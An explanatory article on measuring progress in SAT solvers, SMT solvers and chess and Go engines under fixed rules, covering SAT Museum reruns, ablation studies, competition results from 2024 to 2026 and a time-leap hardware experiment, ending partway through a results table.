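# How much SAT solvers, SMT solvers and game engines have improved while their rules stayed the same

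## Programs that improve while the rules stay the same

SAT solvers, SMT solvers and game engines are programs that search a very large set of possibilities for an answer that fixed rules already determine. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, arrays or a computer's fixed-width words. Engineers use both kinds of solver to look for faults in chips and software. A chess or Go engine chooses moves, and the best engines have long been stronger than every human player.

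SAT solvers, SMT solvers and game engines are far better than they were in the early 1990s, but the problems they solve have hardly changed. A formula with no solution in 1992 has no solution today. These problems have fixed semantics, meaning that what counts as a correct answer, or as a legal and winning game, stays the same. This makes progress unusually easy to measure, because researchers can run a twenty-year-old program on a current problem and judge its answer by the current standard.

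A formula for a SAT solver is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables or their negations. A solution is an assignment of true or false to the variables that makes every clause true. For example, the clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (not y or z) are all true when y and z are true, whatever x is, so the solver answers "satisfiable" and prints the assignment as evidence. Adding a fourth clause, (not y or not z), makes the formula unsatisfiable. Whichever value x takes, one of the first two clauses requires y to be true, and then the third clause requires z to be true while the fourth requires it to be false. A person can work this out by hand, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments, and industrial formulas can have millions of variables. Nearly all modern solvers therefore use clause learning, which turns each dead end into a new clause that rules out similar dead ends.

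SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and whether a problem has a solution can depend on the theory. For example, x + y = 7 and x − y = 2 together give 2x = 9, so the solution over the real numbers is x = 4.5 and y = 2.5, but there is no solution over the integers. Solvers need an agreed definition of each theory, which SMT-LIB, an international initiative that began in 2003, provides. SMT-LIB also keeps a library of test problems, which held 495,180 benchmarks in its 2025 release, according to *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* by Schurr, Bobot and colleagues.

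Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* splits a chess engine into three parts: a representation of the board that generates legal moves, an evaluation and a search. Only the board representation contains the rules. The evaluation turns a position into a number, traditionally in hundredths of a pawn. A rook is worth about 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. In newer engines, a trained neural network does the evaluation. The search plays out sequences of moves, evaluates the positions at the end of them, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option.

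Search gets so much attention because the number of chess positions grows so quickly with depth. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and at 35 moves per turn, looking ten half-moves ahead means nearly three quadrillion positions. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined, which doesn't change the result of the search. Regan estimates that with good pruning, the number of positions grows about sixfold per half-move, reaching some 60 million after ten. Engines also search unpromising moves to a smaller depth, which reduces the growth to less than twofold per half-move, or at most about a thousand positions after ten. However, this shallower search can overlook a mate that the full search would find.

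An engine can get stronger through search gain (exploring better), evaluation gain (judging positions better) or hardware gain (running the same program on a faster machine or for longer).

### Axioms, inference steps and search

Something similar holds for any system that reasons, and there the parts differ in what they can possibly deliver.

A formal system's axioms determine which statements it can prove. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, however large they first become. Set theory can prove the theorem, but no amount of computing will produce a proof within Peano arithmetic.

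The inference steps a solver can use determine how short its proofs can be. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. These constraints translate into six clauses, which an ordinary SAT solver refutes by resolution, a rule for combining two clauses that disagree about one variable. A solver that can do arithmetic modulo 2 can refute the constraints more quickly by adding the equations x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Each variable appears twice and cancels, leaving 0 = 1. The difference is trivial here, but for large, highly interconnected systems of such parity constraints, the shortest resolution proof can be exponentially longer than the arithmetic one.

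When the axioms and the steps are both fixed, only the search can change. The system chooses which step to try next, and better choices lead it to the same proof, or another of the same kind, sooner.

Progress in SAT solving comes from inference steps, search and hardware. New axioms play no part, because any complete proof method for true/false formulas can in principle settle every formula. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) note in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that some solvers now use Gaussian elimination, the method in the parity example, or a division rule from a proof system called cutting planes. Both are new inference steps rather than improvements in search, and neither changes which answers are correct, so the semantics stay fixed.

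Evaluation in a game engine has no exact counterpart in logic. It is most like search, because it guides which lines the engine explores and lets it stop early, without changing what counts as a win. An engine that could search every line to the end of the game would not need evaluation.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, and asked whether a system that acts only on what it can prove could trust a successor whose logic is as strong as its own. Later work, such as *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), studies agents that weigh probabilities instead. Suppose a system that acts only on proofs kept its logic and axioms fixed and rewrote only the part of itself that searches for proofs. Nobody has tested how much a general reasoner could gain this way, but solvers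 and engines have improved under similar constraints for thirty years, with people doing most of the rewriting.

### Where the rules did change

SAT meets the definition exactly. The file format that Johnson and Trick proposed in 1993 is still standard, according to Fichte and his co-authors, and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" are fixed. An answer that was wrong when a solver gave it is therefore still wrong. *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002 - 2020*, a rerun of past champions, left out the 2002 version of the solver zChaff, which had called two provably unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable and printed nine satisfying assignments, all of them wrong.

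The rules for SMT are less stable, because people write the theories and sometimes revise them. The clearest case is division by zero on bit-vectors, the fixed-width words that processors compute with. Under the older definition, a solver could choose the result. In October 2015 Clark Barrett, one of the standard's editors, proposed a single fixed value. Schanda (2015), in *QF_BV and division by zero*, replied on the mailing list that he had been happier with the existing behaviour, though he could see why solver writers might prefer a fixed value. The editors made the change, and Barrett (2017), under the same title, announced that dividing by zero now gives a word of all 1s and that the remainder is the number being divided.

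The change reverses some answers. For example, the claim that some 4-bit x divided by 0000 equals 0000 used to be satisfiable, because the solver could pick 0000 as the result. It is now unsatisfiable, because the result has to be 1111. Barrett promised to check every benchmark and correct the recorded answers before the next release. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010), the official definition of the theory, concedes that not every user prefers the fixed value and justifies it mainly as a simplification for solver developers.

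An old solver that still answers "satisfiable" is applying the old rules correctly, but anyone who reruns it without accounting for the rule change would mark it wrong. Tying the semantics to a version number solves this. In a message quoted in *CVC4 for smtlib 2.6*, Andres Nötzli explained that the solver CVC4 automatically applies the meaning that matches the version of the standard.

Most other revisions have changed less. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) describes version 2.7 as fully backward-compatible with 2.6 and lists only two minor incompatibilities between 2.0 and 2.5, one of them about how to write a quotation mark inside a string. The proposal for version 3 (SMT-LIB, 2021) is a larger change. It replaces the underlying first-order logic with a higher-order one, in which functions can take other functions as arguments, but aims to keep the meaning of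 old files essentially the same. In March, the editor Cesare Tinelli replied to *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3* (Kristoffer, 2026) that no official reference existed yet. SMT semantics are therefore fixed within a version and, with some exceptions, nearly fixed across versions.

Chess is a nearly exact case of fixed rules. Every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, even if nobody knows which. Tables totalling 140 terabytes record the answers for positions with up to seven pieces, although, as Regan remarks, the rules behind them fit on a postcard. One rule complicates this: a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The longest win in the tables takes 545 moves, and some positions that are wins without the rule are draws with it. The world chess federation, FIDE, allowed longer limits for certain endings until 1992.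 Very few games reach such endings, so the effect on engine comparisons is tiny.

Go needs more care because it has several rule sets. Chinese rules count a player's stones and territory, while Japanese rules count territory and captures. Komi, the compensation White receives for moving second, has also risen over the decades. Japanese professionals went from 5.5 to 6.5 points in 2002, and Chinese events use 7.5. If Black leads by 7 points on the board, Black wins by half a point under a komi of 6.5 but loses by half a point under 7.5. A network trained only on games with one komi has learned to evaluate a slightly different game from the one played with the other. Two Go programs are comparable only when they play under the same rules and komi.

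### How people measure progress, and what each measure hides

The usual test for a solver is to count how many formulas in a set it solves within a time limit. The SAT Competition ranked solvers this way in 2009, according to its *SAT 2009 Competition* page. It broke ties by total time and excluded a solver from any category in which it gave a wrong answer. The organisers had heard complaints that under earlier scoring a solver's result depended on which other solvers had entered, a problem that a plain count avoids.

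However, the number of formulas solved depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran the modern solver Glucose on two sets of formulas with a time limit of 900 seconds. It solved 225 of the 241 formulas from a 1992–93 challenge, most of them in under a second. It solved 189 of the 200 formulas in a newer set, with an average time of about 86 seconds. The older set is of little use for comparing good modern solvers, because it has few formulas left to solve.

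Counting solved problems also makes large gains in speed look small. If each step up in size doubles the running time for a family of formulas, a solver that is a thousand times faster solves only about ten more of them within the same time limit. A score called PAR-2 restores some of the timing information by averaging the running times and counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit, a factor chosen by convention. A failure under a 20-minute limit therefore counts as 40 minutes.

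Counts from different years are also hard to compare. Schurr and colleagues assembled two decades of SMT competition results but could not compute a performance ranking across them because both the machines and the benchmarks had changed. For SAT, Biere, Fleury and colleagues avoid this problem in *The SAT Museum* by porting historic solvers to modern compilers and running old and new solvers on the same hardware.

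A cactus plot shows how many problems each solver finishes within any given time limit, which is more informative than a single count. Each curve plots one solver's running times on the problems it solved, sorted from shortest to longest. A curve that extends further right and stays lower is better. Because each solver's times are sorted separately, the fiftieth points on two curves may belong to different formulas, and two solvers with identical curves might have no solved problem in common.

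The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that takes, for each problem, the fastest result of any solver in the group. It shows what a field can do collectively. No one can run it, because that would require knowing in advance which solver will be fastest on each problem. A new solver improves it by being fastest on even one problem.

It is hard to divide the credit for progress among solvers. Suppose solvers A and A′ are near-copies that solve the same 100 problems, and B solves 10 others. The virtual best solver, which combines all three, solves 110. Counting the problems each solver solves makes A and A′ look equally important, though either one makes the other redundant. If we instead count the problems the group would lose without each solver, A and A′ score zero and B scores 10. In a talk summarised in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte,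 Järvisalo and colleagues, Lars Kotthoff argued for the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a solver's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Here it gives A and A′ 50 each and B 10. He also described a variant that takes account of when each solver appeared, so that a solver that led its field in 2001 still gets credit after later ones overtook it.

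Games have no problem set to count, so engine developers use Elo ratings, which convert a difference between two players into an expected score. If one player is rated x points above the other, the expected share of the points is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

A program rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or just under 76%. A draw counts as half a point, so 76 points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and the rating would be the same. A rating applies to a program on a particular machine with a particular thinking time, and it is relative to the opponents the program played. Games between computers alone do not connect these ratings to the human scale.

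Elo ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan considers what would follow if today's best engine could draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If that share is half, the engine always scores at least 25%, and the Elo formula caps any opponent's lead at about 191 points. If the share is 90%, the cap is about 35 points. Shrinking Elo gains at the top may therefore mean that chess leaves little room for better results, even as programs keep getting faster at finding the same moves.

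## SAT solvers from 1992 to the present, rerun on one machine

In 2019 João Marques-Silva gave an invited talk called "SAT: Disruption, Demise and Resurgence". According to Biere and colleagues, he claimed that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades, and Karem Sakallah made the same claim at a seminar in 2023. Marques-Silva and Sakallah wrote GRASP, the solver that introduced clause learning in the 1990s. Biere's team disagreed with the claim and created the SAT Museum partly in response.

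They tried to recover every solver that had won a SAT competition since 2002, and added GRASP, the 1992 winner Boehm1 and a few others of historical interest. Most links to the old source code no longer worked, so some of the original authors searched their old computers for it. For three solvers the team had only a compiled program. The others needed nearly 10,000 lines of patches, counting build files. Several old solvers had fixed limits on the length of a line or clause and silently cut off anything longer, so they worked on a different formula from the one in the file. Boehm1 could not read formulas with more than 1,000 variables. After the repairs, no run on the team's six sets of competition problems gave a wrong answer.

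Every solver ran on the same cluster of processors from 2016, with 127 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. (The slides for two of the team's talks mistakenly give the limit as 500 seconds. The paper gives 5,000, and the plotted running times extend that far.) Because the hardware was the same, the differences between solvers come only from changes to the programs.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, extended the series to the 2023 winner and to a much larger test, 5,355 problems that the competition's organisers had gathered for an anniversary track in 2022. These are the counts for the solvers that brought in the main techniques:

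| Solver | What it brought in | Solved, 2022 problems (of 400) | Solved, anniversary problems (of 5,355) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boehm1-1992 | Backtracking search (first competition winner) | 14 | 831 |
| grasp-1997 | Clause learning | 7 | 795 |
| chaff-2001 | Watched literals, activity-based branching | 47 | 1,715 |
| berkmin-2003 | Branching on recently learned clauses | 77 | 2,142 |
| satelite-gti-2005 | Preprocessing | 148 | 2,598 |
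| minisat-2008 | Preprocessing and search in one program | 190 | 3,027 |
| precosat-2009 | Inprocessing | 173 | 3,004 |
| glucose-2011 | A better rule for deleting learned clauses | 191 | 3,214 |
| maple-comsps-drup-2016 | Mode switching | 237 | 3,570 |
| kissat-2020 | Local search, tuned target phases | 276 | 3,886 |
| kissat-mab-2021 | Automatic choice between branching rules | 284 | 3,953 |
| sbva-cadical-2023 | Bounded variable addition | 272 | 3,906 |

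### The techniques in the order they arrived

Boehm1 used plain backtracking search. The solver picks a variable and gives it a value. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals (variables or their negations) are false, the last one must be true. Setting these forced values is called propagation. If every literal in a clause becomes false, the solver returns to its latest choice and tries the other value.

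Backtracking search tends to make the same mistake many times. Suppose a large formula includes the clauses (not a or b), (not c or d), (not b or not d or e) and (not d or not e). The solver sets a to true, which forces b to be true. It then sets x, which appears only in other clauses, to true. Next it sets c to true, which forces d to be true. Since b and d are both true, the third clause forces e to be true, but the fourth clause doesn't allow d and e to both be true. Because of this conflict, the solver changes c to false and carries on. If it later goes back and sets x to false, it can set c to true again and reach the same conflict, though x had nothing to do with it.

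Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) finds the cause of the conflict. It starts from the clause that failed, (not d or not e), and takes the clause that forced e, which was (not b or not d or e). One contains e and the other contains not e, so resolution combines them into (not b or not d). Only one variable in this new clause, d, got its value after the latest choice, so the analysis stops there and the solver adds the clause to the formula. Since b has been true since the first choice, d should have been false since then too. The solver jumps straight back to that point, undoing the assignment to x on the way, and sets d to false. The second clause then makes c false. The new clause prevents the same conflict from recurring later in the search.

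Surprisingly, GRASP comes last in the table. It solves 7 problems to Boehm1's 14 on the 2022 set, and 795 to 831 on the anniversary set. The order depends on the problems, and GRASP leads 35 to 19 on the 2011 set, but the first clause-learning solver was not generally better than the earlier backtracking solvers. Biere's team point to GRASP's rule for choosing the next variable, which tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible and took a great deal of computation at every step.

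Chaff (2001) reduced the time spent on both propagation and branching. Earlier solvers kept counters for every clause and updated them whenever one of its variables got a value. Chaff watches only two non-false literals in each clause and checks the clause only when one of them becomes false. It then searches for another non-false literal to watch, and if it can't find one, the other watched literal has to be true. In a clause of ten literals, eight can become false without the solver checking it. The reasoning steps stay the same but take less time, as they would on a faster computer.

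Chaff's branching rule, VSIDS, keeps an activity score for each literal and raises it when the literal appears in a newly learned clause. Scores decay over time, and the solver branches on the literal with the highest score. This focuses the search on literals from recent conflicts, and the solver updates scores only when it reaches a conflict. Chaff solved 47 of the 2022 problems and 1,715 of the anniversary problems, more than twice GRASP's total on the anniversary set. BerkMin's refinements to the branching rule raised these totals to 77 and 2,142.

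Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search begins. The most important method is bounded variable elimination. Suppose x appears in only five clauses: (not x or a), (not x or b), (not x or c), (x or not a or not b) and (x or d). Resolving each clause that contains "not x" with each that contains x gives six clauses. Two of them contain both a variable and its negation, so they are always true and the solver drops them. The remaining four are (a or d), (b or d), (c or d) and (c or not a or not b). These can replace the original five, which removes x from the formula. The solver eliminates a variable only when this does not increase the number of clauses.

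Most of the jump in performance that the Museum paper puts at the introduction of preprocessing, one of its largest, came from the solver MiniSat itself. SatElite-GTI, the 2005 winner, was a preprocessor attached to MiniSat, and MiniSat also entered that year without it. In the reruns, the combination solves 148 of the 2022 problems and MiniSat alone solves 135, but MiniSat alone does better on the 2021 problems, 141 to 118, and the two tie at 110 on the 2023 problems. MiniSat improved on BerkMin, which solves 77, because it shortened learned clauses by removing redundant literals and had a much more efficient implementation. The 2008 version of MiniSat combined preprocessing and search in one program and solves 190.

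Solvers also began to restart much more often. A restart throws away the current choices but keeps the learned clauses and activity scores. *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, 2011) traces the idea to a 1998 study of unpredictable running times. A search can get stuck for an exponentially long time in a region with no solutions, and a restart lets it leave. MiniSat restarted after 100, 100, 200, 100, 100, 200 and then 400 conflicts, and so on. RSat, the 2007 winner, restarted faster and added phase saving, which gives a variable its previous value when the solver returns to it, so the solver doesn't have to solve the same subproblem again after a restart. RSat solves 141 of the 2022 problems and the 2006 MiniSat solves 147, but later solvers all adopted RSat's combination of fast restarts and phase saving.

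Learned clauses accumulate and slow propagation, so a solver has to delete most of them. Glucose decides which to keep by counting the different choices that led to the values of a clause's literals, a number called the clause's glue. In the earlier example, (not b or not d) has a glue of two, because b got its value after the first choice and d after the third. Glucose favors clauses with low glue because they tend to be useful again. Its 2011 version solves 191 of the problems from 2022, one more than the 2008 MiniSat, but on problems from the 2004 competition it solves 246 to MiniSat's 210.

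PrecoSAT (2009) was the first winner to repeat the simplification during the search, a technique called inprocessing. Each simplification takes time away from the search, and Biere's team say it is difficult to decide when to simplify and for how long. PrecoSAT solves 17 fewer of the 2022 problems than the 2008 MiniSat. The 2014 version of PrecoSAT's successor, Lingeling, solves 205 of the 2022 problems and 3,470 of the anniversary problems.

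The 2016 winner, from the MapleSAT family, used Chanseok Oh's idea of alternating between two search modes. Few restarts and long assignments work better on satisfiable formulas, while many restarts and short assignments work better on unsatisfiable ones. The solver alternates because whether a formula is satisfiable isn't known in advance. Alternating brought the number of problems solved to 237. The 2016 solver also changed its branching rule once, after 2,500 seconds, and on the 2002 problems its curve climbs steeply right after the change. For some problems, changing the branching rule evidently helped more than another forty minutes with the wrong one would have. The next two winners added other techniques and also solved 237, and the 2019 winner solved 245.

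CaDiCaL and Kissat, both from Biere's group, added local search and target phases. Local search starts with a value for every variable and changes one at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. Target phases steer the solver back towards the longest conflict-free assignment it has found so far. Kissat, which won the 2020 SAT Competition, solved 276 of the 2022 competition's problems in the Museum's rerun. A 2021 version by other researchers, which uses a learning rule to pick between two branching methods as it runs, solved 284.

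The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, does the reverse of variable elimination. For example, the six clauses (a or d), (a or e), (b or d), (b or e), (c or d) and (c or e) hold exactly when a, b and c are all true or d and e are both true. With a new variable x, five clauses are enough: (not x or a), (not x or b), (not x or c), (x or d) and (x or e). The saving grows with size, and the same method turns 100 × 100 = 10,000 clauses into 200. The new variable can also make much shorter proofs possible. Strictly, this is a new inference step rather than better search.

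### Which techniques matter

Successive winners differ in many ways at once, so the table of counts can't show how much any one technique contributed. A 2016 solver has mode switching, but it also has eight years of other changes that the 2008 version of MiniSat lacks. Biere's team leaves this question to later work. The usual way to answer it is an ablation, which switches off one technique and keeps the rest of the solver the same.

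Katebi and his co-authors, who include both proponents of the stagnation claim, tested MiniSat 2.2 on 1,000 problems from 12 application areas, such as circuit testing, planning and software verification. They shuffled each problem ten ways, because the order of variables and clauses can greatly change a solver's running time, and allowed 1,000 seconds per run.

| MiniSat 2.2 | Runs solved (of 10,000) | Loss |
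| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on | 9,068 | |
| No restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Counters instead of watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| Older branching rule instead of VSIDS | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Clause learning has by far the largest effect, but its figure also includes the effect of jumping back over several choices at once, which the version without learning can't do. That version still analyses every conflict, because VSIDS needs the result, and then discards the learned clause, so it does much of the work of learning without the benefit.

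The losses vary widely between applications. Without clause learning, the number of runs solved falls from 87 of 100 to none on network configuration problems, from 150 of 300 to 19 in bioinformatics, and only from 1,000 to 965 on circuit testing. Restarts hurt in one area, term rewriting, where MiniSat solves 446 of 500 runs without them and 420 with them.

In the ablation, removing clause learning from a 2010 solver cuts the number of solved runs nearly in half, yet GRASP, the first solver with clause learning, did no better than its predecessors on most of the Museum's problem sets. Most likely, clause learning helps only when combined with fast propagation and a good branching rule, since each learned clause adds to the work of propagation and VSIDS gets its information from conflicts. If so, the 4,231 runs attributed to clause learning also depend partly on watched literals and VSIDS,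 and adding up the losses in the table would count the same gains several times.

The ablations of newer techniques show much smaller effects. Vivification, for example, takes a clause, assumes its literals are false one at a time, and propagates after each. If a conflict appears early, or propagation settles one of the remaining literals, the solver can shorten the clause. *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018) tested it on 1,450 problems from the competitions of 2014, 2016 and 2017. CaDiCaL's 2018 version solved 910 without vivification and 933 with it. The previous year's version solved 845, so vivification accounts for about a quarter of the year's improvement.

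Fleury and Kaufmann (2024), in *Life span of SAT techniques*, then ran a wider test with CaDiCaL on the problems of every competition from 2009 to 2023. They varied four techniques: vivification, a less restrictive form of variable elimination, and two ways of removing or shortening clauses. Turning one technique off usually changed the number of problems solved from a given year by fewer than ten, up or down. The results did not support any of their expectations, which were that switching a technique off would always hurt, that each technique would help most around the year of its invention, before other solvers copied it and the competition problems changed, and that some techniques could stand in for one another.

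Across all years, the default version, with three of the four techniques on, solved 3,764 of 5,236 problems. With all three off, it solved 3,753. Turning off only vivification raised the total slightly, to 3,776. Turning off only the more generous variable elimination lowered it to 3,757, although the Museum paper names more aggressive variable elimination as one cause of the second large jump. By contrast, forcing the solver always to try "true" first, instead of using its saved values, cut the total to 3,340, and always trying "false" first cut it to 3,251.

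It is unclear why the two studies of vivification disagree. Fleury and Kaufmann used a later version of CaDiCaL with several other methods that can do part of the same work, and they note that Kissat schedules vivification better. They also warn that Biere tuned CaDiCaL's default settings on the problems of 2016 to 2018, so those settings should fit one another well. They conclude that switching techniques on and off one at a time is a bad way to test them, because the techniques influence each other too much. This warning is fair for the small effects but applies less to the large ones, since a loss of 400 problems is hard to explain by interactions between techniques.

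### Was there a breakthrough after 2001?

The Museum reports that Chaff solves 1,715 of the anniversary problems, while the 2019 winner, which was current when Marques-Silva gave his talk or shortly afterwards, solves 3,703. On the 2022 problems, Chaff solves 47 and the 2019 winner solves 245. These results refute the claim if it means that solvers have hardly improved since Chaff.

The counts don't settle the claim about breakthroughs. Biere's team see large jumps every three to five years with slow progress in between, but nobody has shown that any single technique since 2001 contributed as much as clause learning or VSIDS did. Without VSIDS, MiniSat solved 2,136 fewer runs out of 10,000, while the newer techniques that Fleury and Kaufmann tested made almost no difference individually. Nobody has run an ablation of a 2020s solver that covers every major technique, so mode switching or the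 combination of local search and target phases, for example, could have a larger effect. On present evidence, much of the improvement after about 2005 came from many modest changes and careful engineering.

The amount of improvement also depends on how solvers are used. Many applications call a solver thousands of times on closely related formulas. Biere's team cite a 2021 study in which Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat inside MaxSAT solvers, which try to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The newer solvers beat MiniSat on only two families of problems, so the stagnation claim was fairly accurate for this use. But in another repeated use, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin. On formulas from SMT problems about fixed-width words, Bruno Dutertre found that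 newer solvers did improve on MiniSat but ranked differently than in the competition, whose second-best solver came seventh in his tests.

### Do the problems favour the newer solvers?

The Museum acknowledges two possible sources of bias. Its authors have all entered the SAT Competition or helped to organise it, so a finding of steady progress suits them. Developers also tune their solvers on past competitions. The 2022 winner was built on the 2021 winner, so it had probably been tuned on every 2021 problem, whereas the 2022 problems were new to it.

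Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern competition, had worried that recent organisers' choice of problems might favour newer solvers. The team therefore reran everything on the 2011 problems, which different organisers had chosen. The solvers ranked in almost the same order, but the gaps between them changed. The 2022 winner solves 249 of the 2011 problems, 17% more than the 212 solved by Glucose's 2011 version. On the 2020 problems it solves nearly twice as many, 277 against 140, and on the 2002 problems it solves 80 of 100 against 75. It is therefore safe to conclude that newer solvers are better, but any figure for how much better depends heavily on the problems.

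One reason may be that the competition screens out easy problems. The SAT Competition rules for 2026 require each team to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of which MiniSat can't solve within a minute. Choosing problems this way makes MiniSat look worse in a comparison than it would on an unscreened set.

The rule that teams bring their own problems creates another bias, which is clearest in 2023. Here are four solvers on four sets of problems:

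| Problems | minisat-2008 | cadical-2019 | kissat-mab-hywalk-2022 | sbva-cadical-2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 (324) | 210 | 255 | 263 | 261 |
| 2022 (400) | 190 | 266 | 281 | 272 |
| 2023 (400) | 141 | 256 | 232 | 285 |
| Anniversary (5,355) | 3,027 | 3,784 | 3,930 | 3,906 |

The 2023 winner solves 53 more of the 2023 problems than the 2022 winner, but fewer in every other set. Of the 400 problems in the 2023 set, 306 were newly submitted, according to the summary of the 2023 SAT Competition. Discussing the surprising result in their 2024 slides, Biere's team write that teams had arguably submitted problems that suit these techniques, such as pigeonhole problems (fitting more pigeons into holes than there are holes) and collisions in hash functions. They also ask whether many teams were betting on the same kind of problem. This need not be improper, since people who invent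 a technique usually have problems at hand that it solves.

Bounded variable addition also explains only part of the lead. CaDiCaL's 2019 version, which doesn't have it, solves 256 of the 2023 problems, 24 more than the 2022 winner. CaDiCaL has more kinds of inprocessing than Kissat, which may have helped on the 2023 problems. The remaining 29 problems of the lead are due to bounded variable addition and four years of other changes to CaDiCaL. On the 2022 problems, the same comparison shows a gain of only 6.

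Some of the gain remains outside the 2023 set, though. The 2023 winner solves 34 anniversary problems that no other solver in the collection solves, the highest such count of any program. It also solves the most unsatisfiable problems, 2,039, but falls behind on the satisfiable ones. New variables help to prove that no solution exists, as theory predicts.

Small differences between neighbouring years mean little. In the Museum's rerun, the 2021 winner beats the 2022 winner on the 2022 problems, 284 to 281, but loses to it on the 2021 problems, 284 to 290.

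In the 2024 slides, a new version of Kissat solves 301 of the 2022 problems and 290 of the 2023 problems. It beats the best earlier count on both sets, whereas its predecessors gained on one set and lost on the other. Both sets were already public, so its developers could have tuned it on them. The 2024 competition was a better test because most of its problems had not appeared in earlier competitions.

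### The competitions from 2024 to 2026

*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kissat won the main track, which gives each solver a single processor core, by solving 306 of 400 problems. The runner-up solved 290. Of the 400 problems, 300 had never been used in a competition, and the organisers drew the other 100 at random from the anniversary set. Kissat also ranked first on the satisfiable problems and on the unsatisfiable ones. The runners-up are based on earlier versions of Kissat, according to Biere's group at the University of Freiburg (*SAT Competition 2024 Medals*).

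*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 problems, up from the 2024 champion's 306. A Kissat entered by Biere's group solved 321, and a third descendant of Kissat solved 317. Biere's group had spent the year on CaDiCaL and submitted essentially the same Kissat as before, according to *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025). That almost unchanged solver gained about 15 problems because the problem set and the cluster were new, so AE-Kissat-MAB's real lead over the 2024 champion was closer to 6 problems than to 21. The new cluster had a memory limit of 30 gigabytes, where developers were used to 128, and several runs crashed on very large formulas or proofs.

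A combination of Kissat and Satsuma, a program that breaks symmetries, won the 2026 main track. Many formulas stay the same when some of their variables swap places. In a pigeonhole problem, for instance, all the pigeons are interchangeable, and a solver that ignores this may rule out each arrangement separately. Symmetry breaking adds clauses that allow only one representative of each group of equivalent assignments. The combined solver solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the news page of SAtRes, a research group that took part. The lower number does not mean that solvers got worse, since SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists yet another cluster for 2026, with a memory limit of 32 gigabytes and between 300 and 600 problems.

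Most of these winners come from a small family of programs. In July 2026 the competition gave Biere an award for open-source solvers whose code many winners were built on. Shared code lets a good idea spread within a year, because a team can add one technique to a strong solver and keep the rest. It also means that successive winners are not independent attempts, and that a solver designed differently from the start has to compete against three decades of tuning.

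Satsuma also took part in the 2026 tracks for parallel computers, where SAtRes attached it to Mallob, a system that runs many solvers at once and shares their learned clauses. Mallob solved 300 problems on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. If these tracks used the same problems as the main track, Mallob solved about 25 more of them with up to 32 times as much processor time, and answers came much sooner.

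## Old SAT solvers on new computers, new solvers on old computers

The SAT Museum ran every solver on one machine, so its results can't show how much of the progress since the 1990s came from faster computers. To find out, Fichte and colleagues ran a time-leap experiment in 2020, with old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. They took the idea from Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about mixed-integer programming, a branch of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

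The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999 running at 467 MHz. The new one, bought in 2019, had Intel Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver attempted the same 200 problems without parallel processing, with 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. Few Intel computers from around 2002 had more memory than that.

Of the old solvers, run on the Xeon, siege (2003) solved 93 problems, Grasp (1996) solved 76 and zChaff (2001) solved 71. Of the new solvers, run on the Pentium, Glucose (2016) solved 106, CaDiCaL (2019) solved 98 and MapleSat19, which had won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 77. The virtual best solver for each group solved 124.

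Fichte's team had not checked the solvers' answers. When they did, they found that zChaff had given nine wrong ones and that Grasp had a bug in its parser, the part that reads the formula, which made its behaviour unpredictable. In a revision dated February 2021, Fichte and colleagues replaced both with Forklift and Jerusat, two solvers from 2003. They also ran the Xeon at its base speed of 2.6 GHz, because a processor at top speed may slow itself down when it gets hot, and the results are then hard to reproduce. Here are the counts from both versions, out of 200:

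| Solver | Pentium, 2020 version | Xeon, 2020 version | Pentium, revision | Xeon, revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | dropped | dropped |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | dropped | dropped |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | | | 38 | 71 |
| Forklift (2003) | | | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
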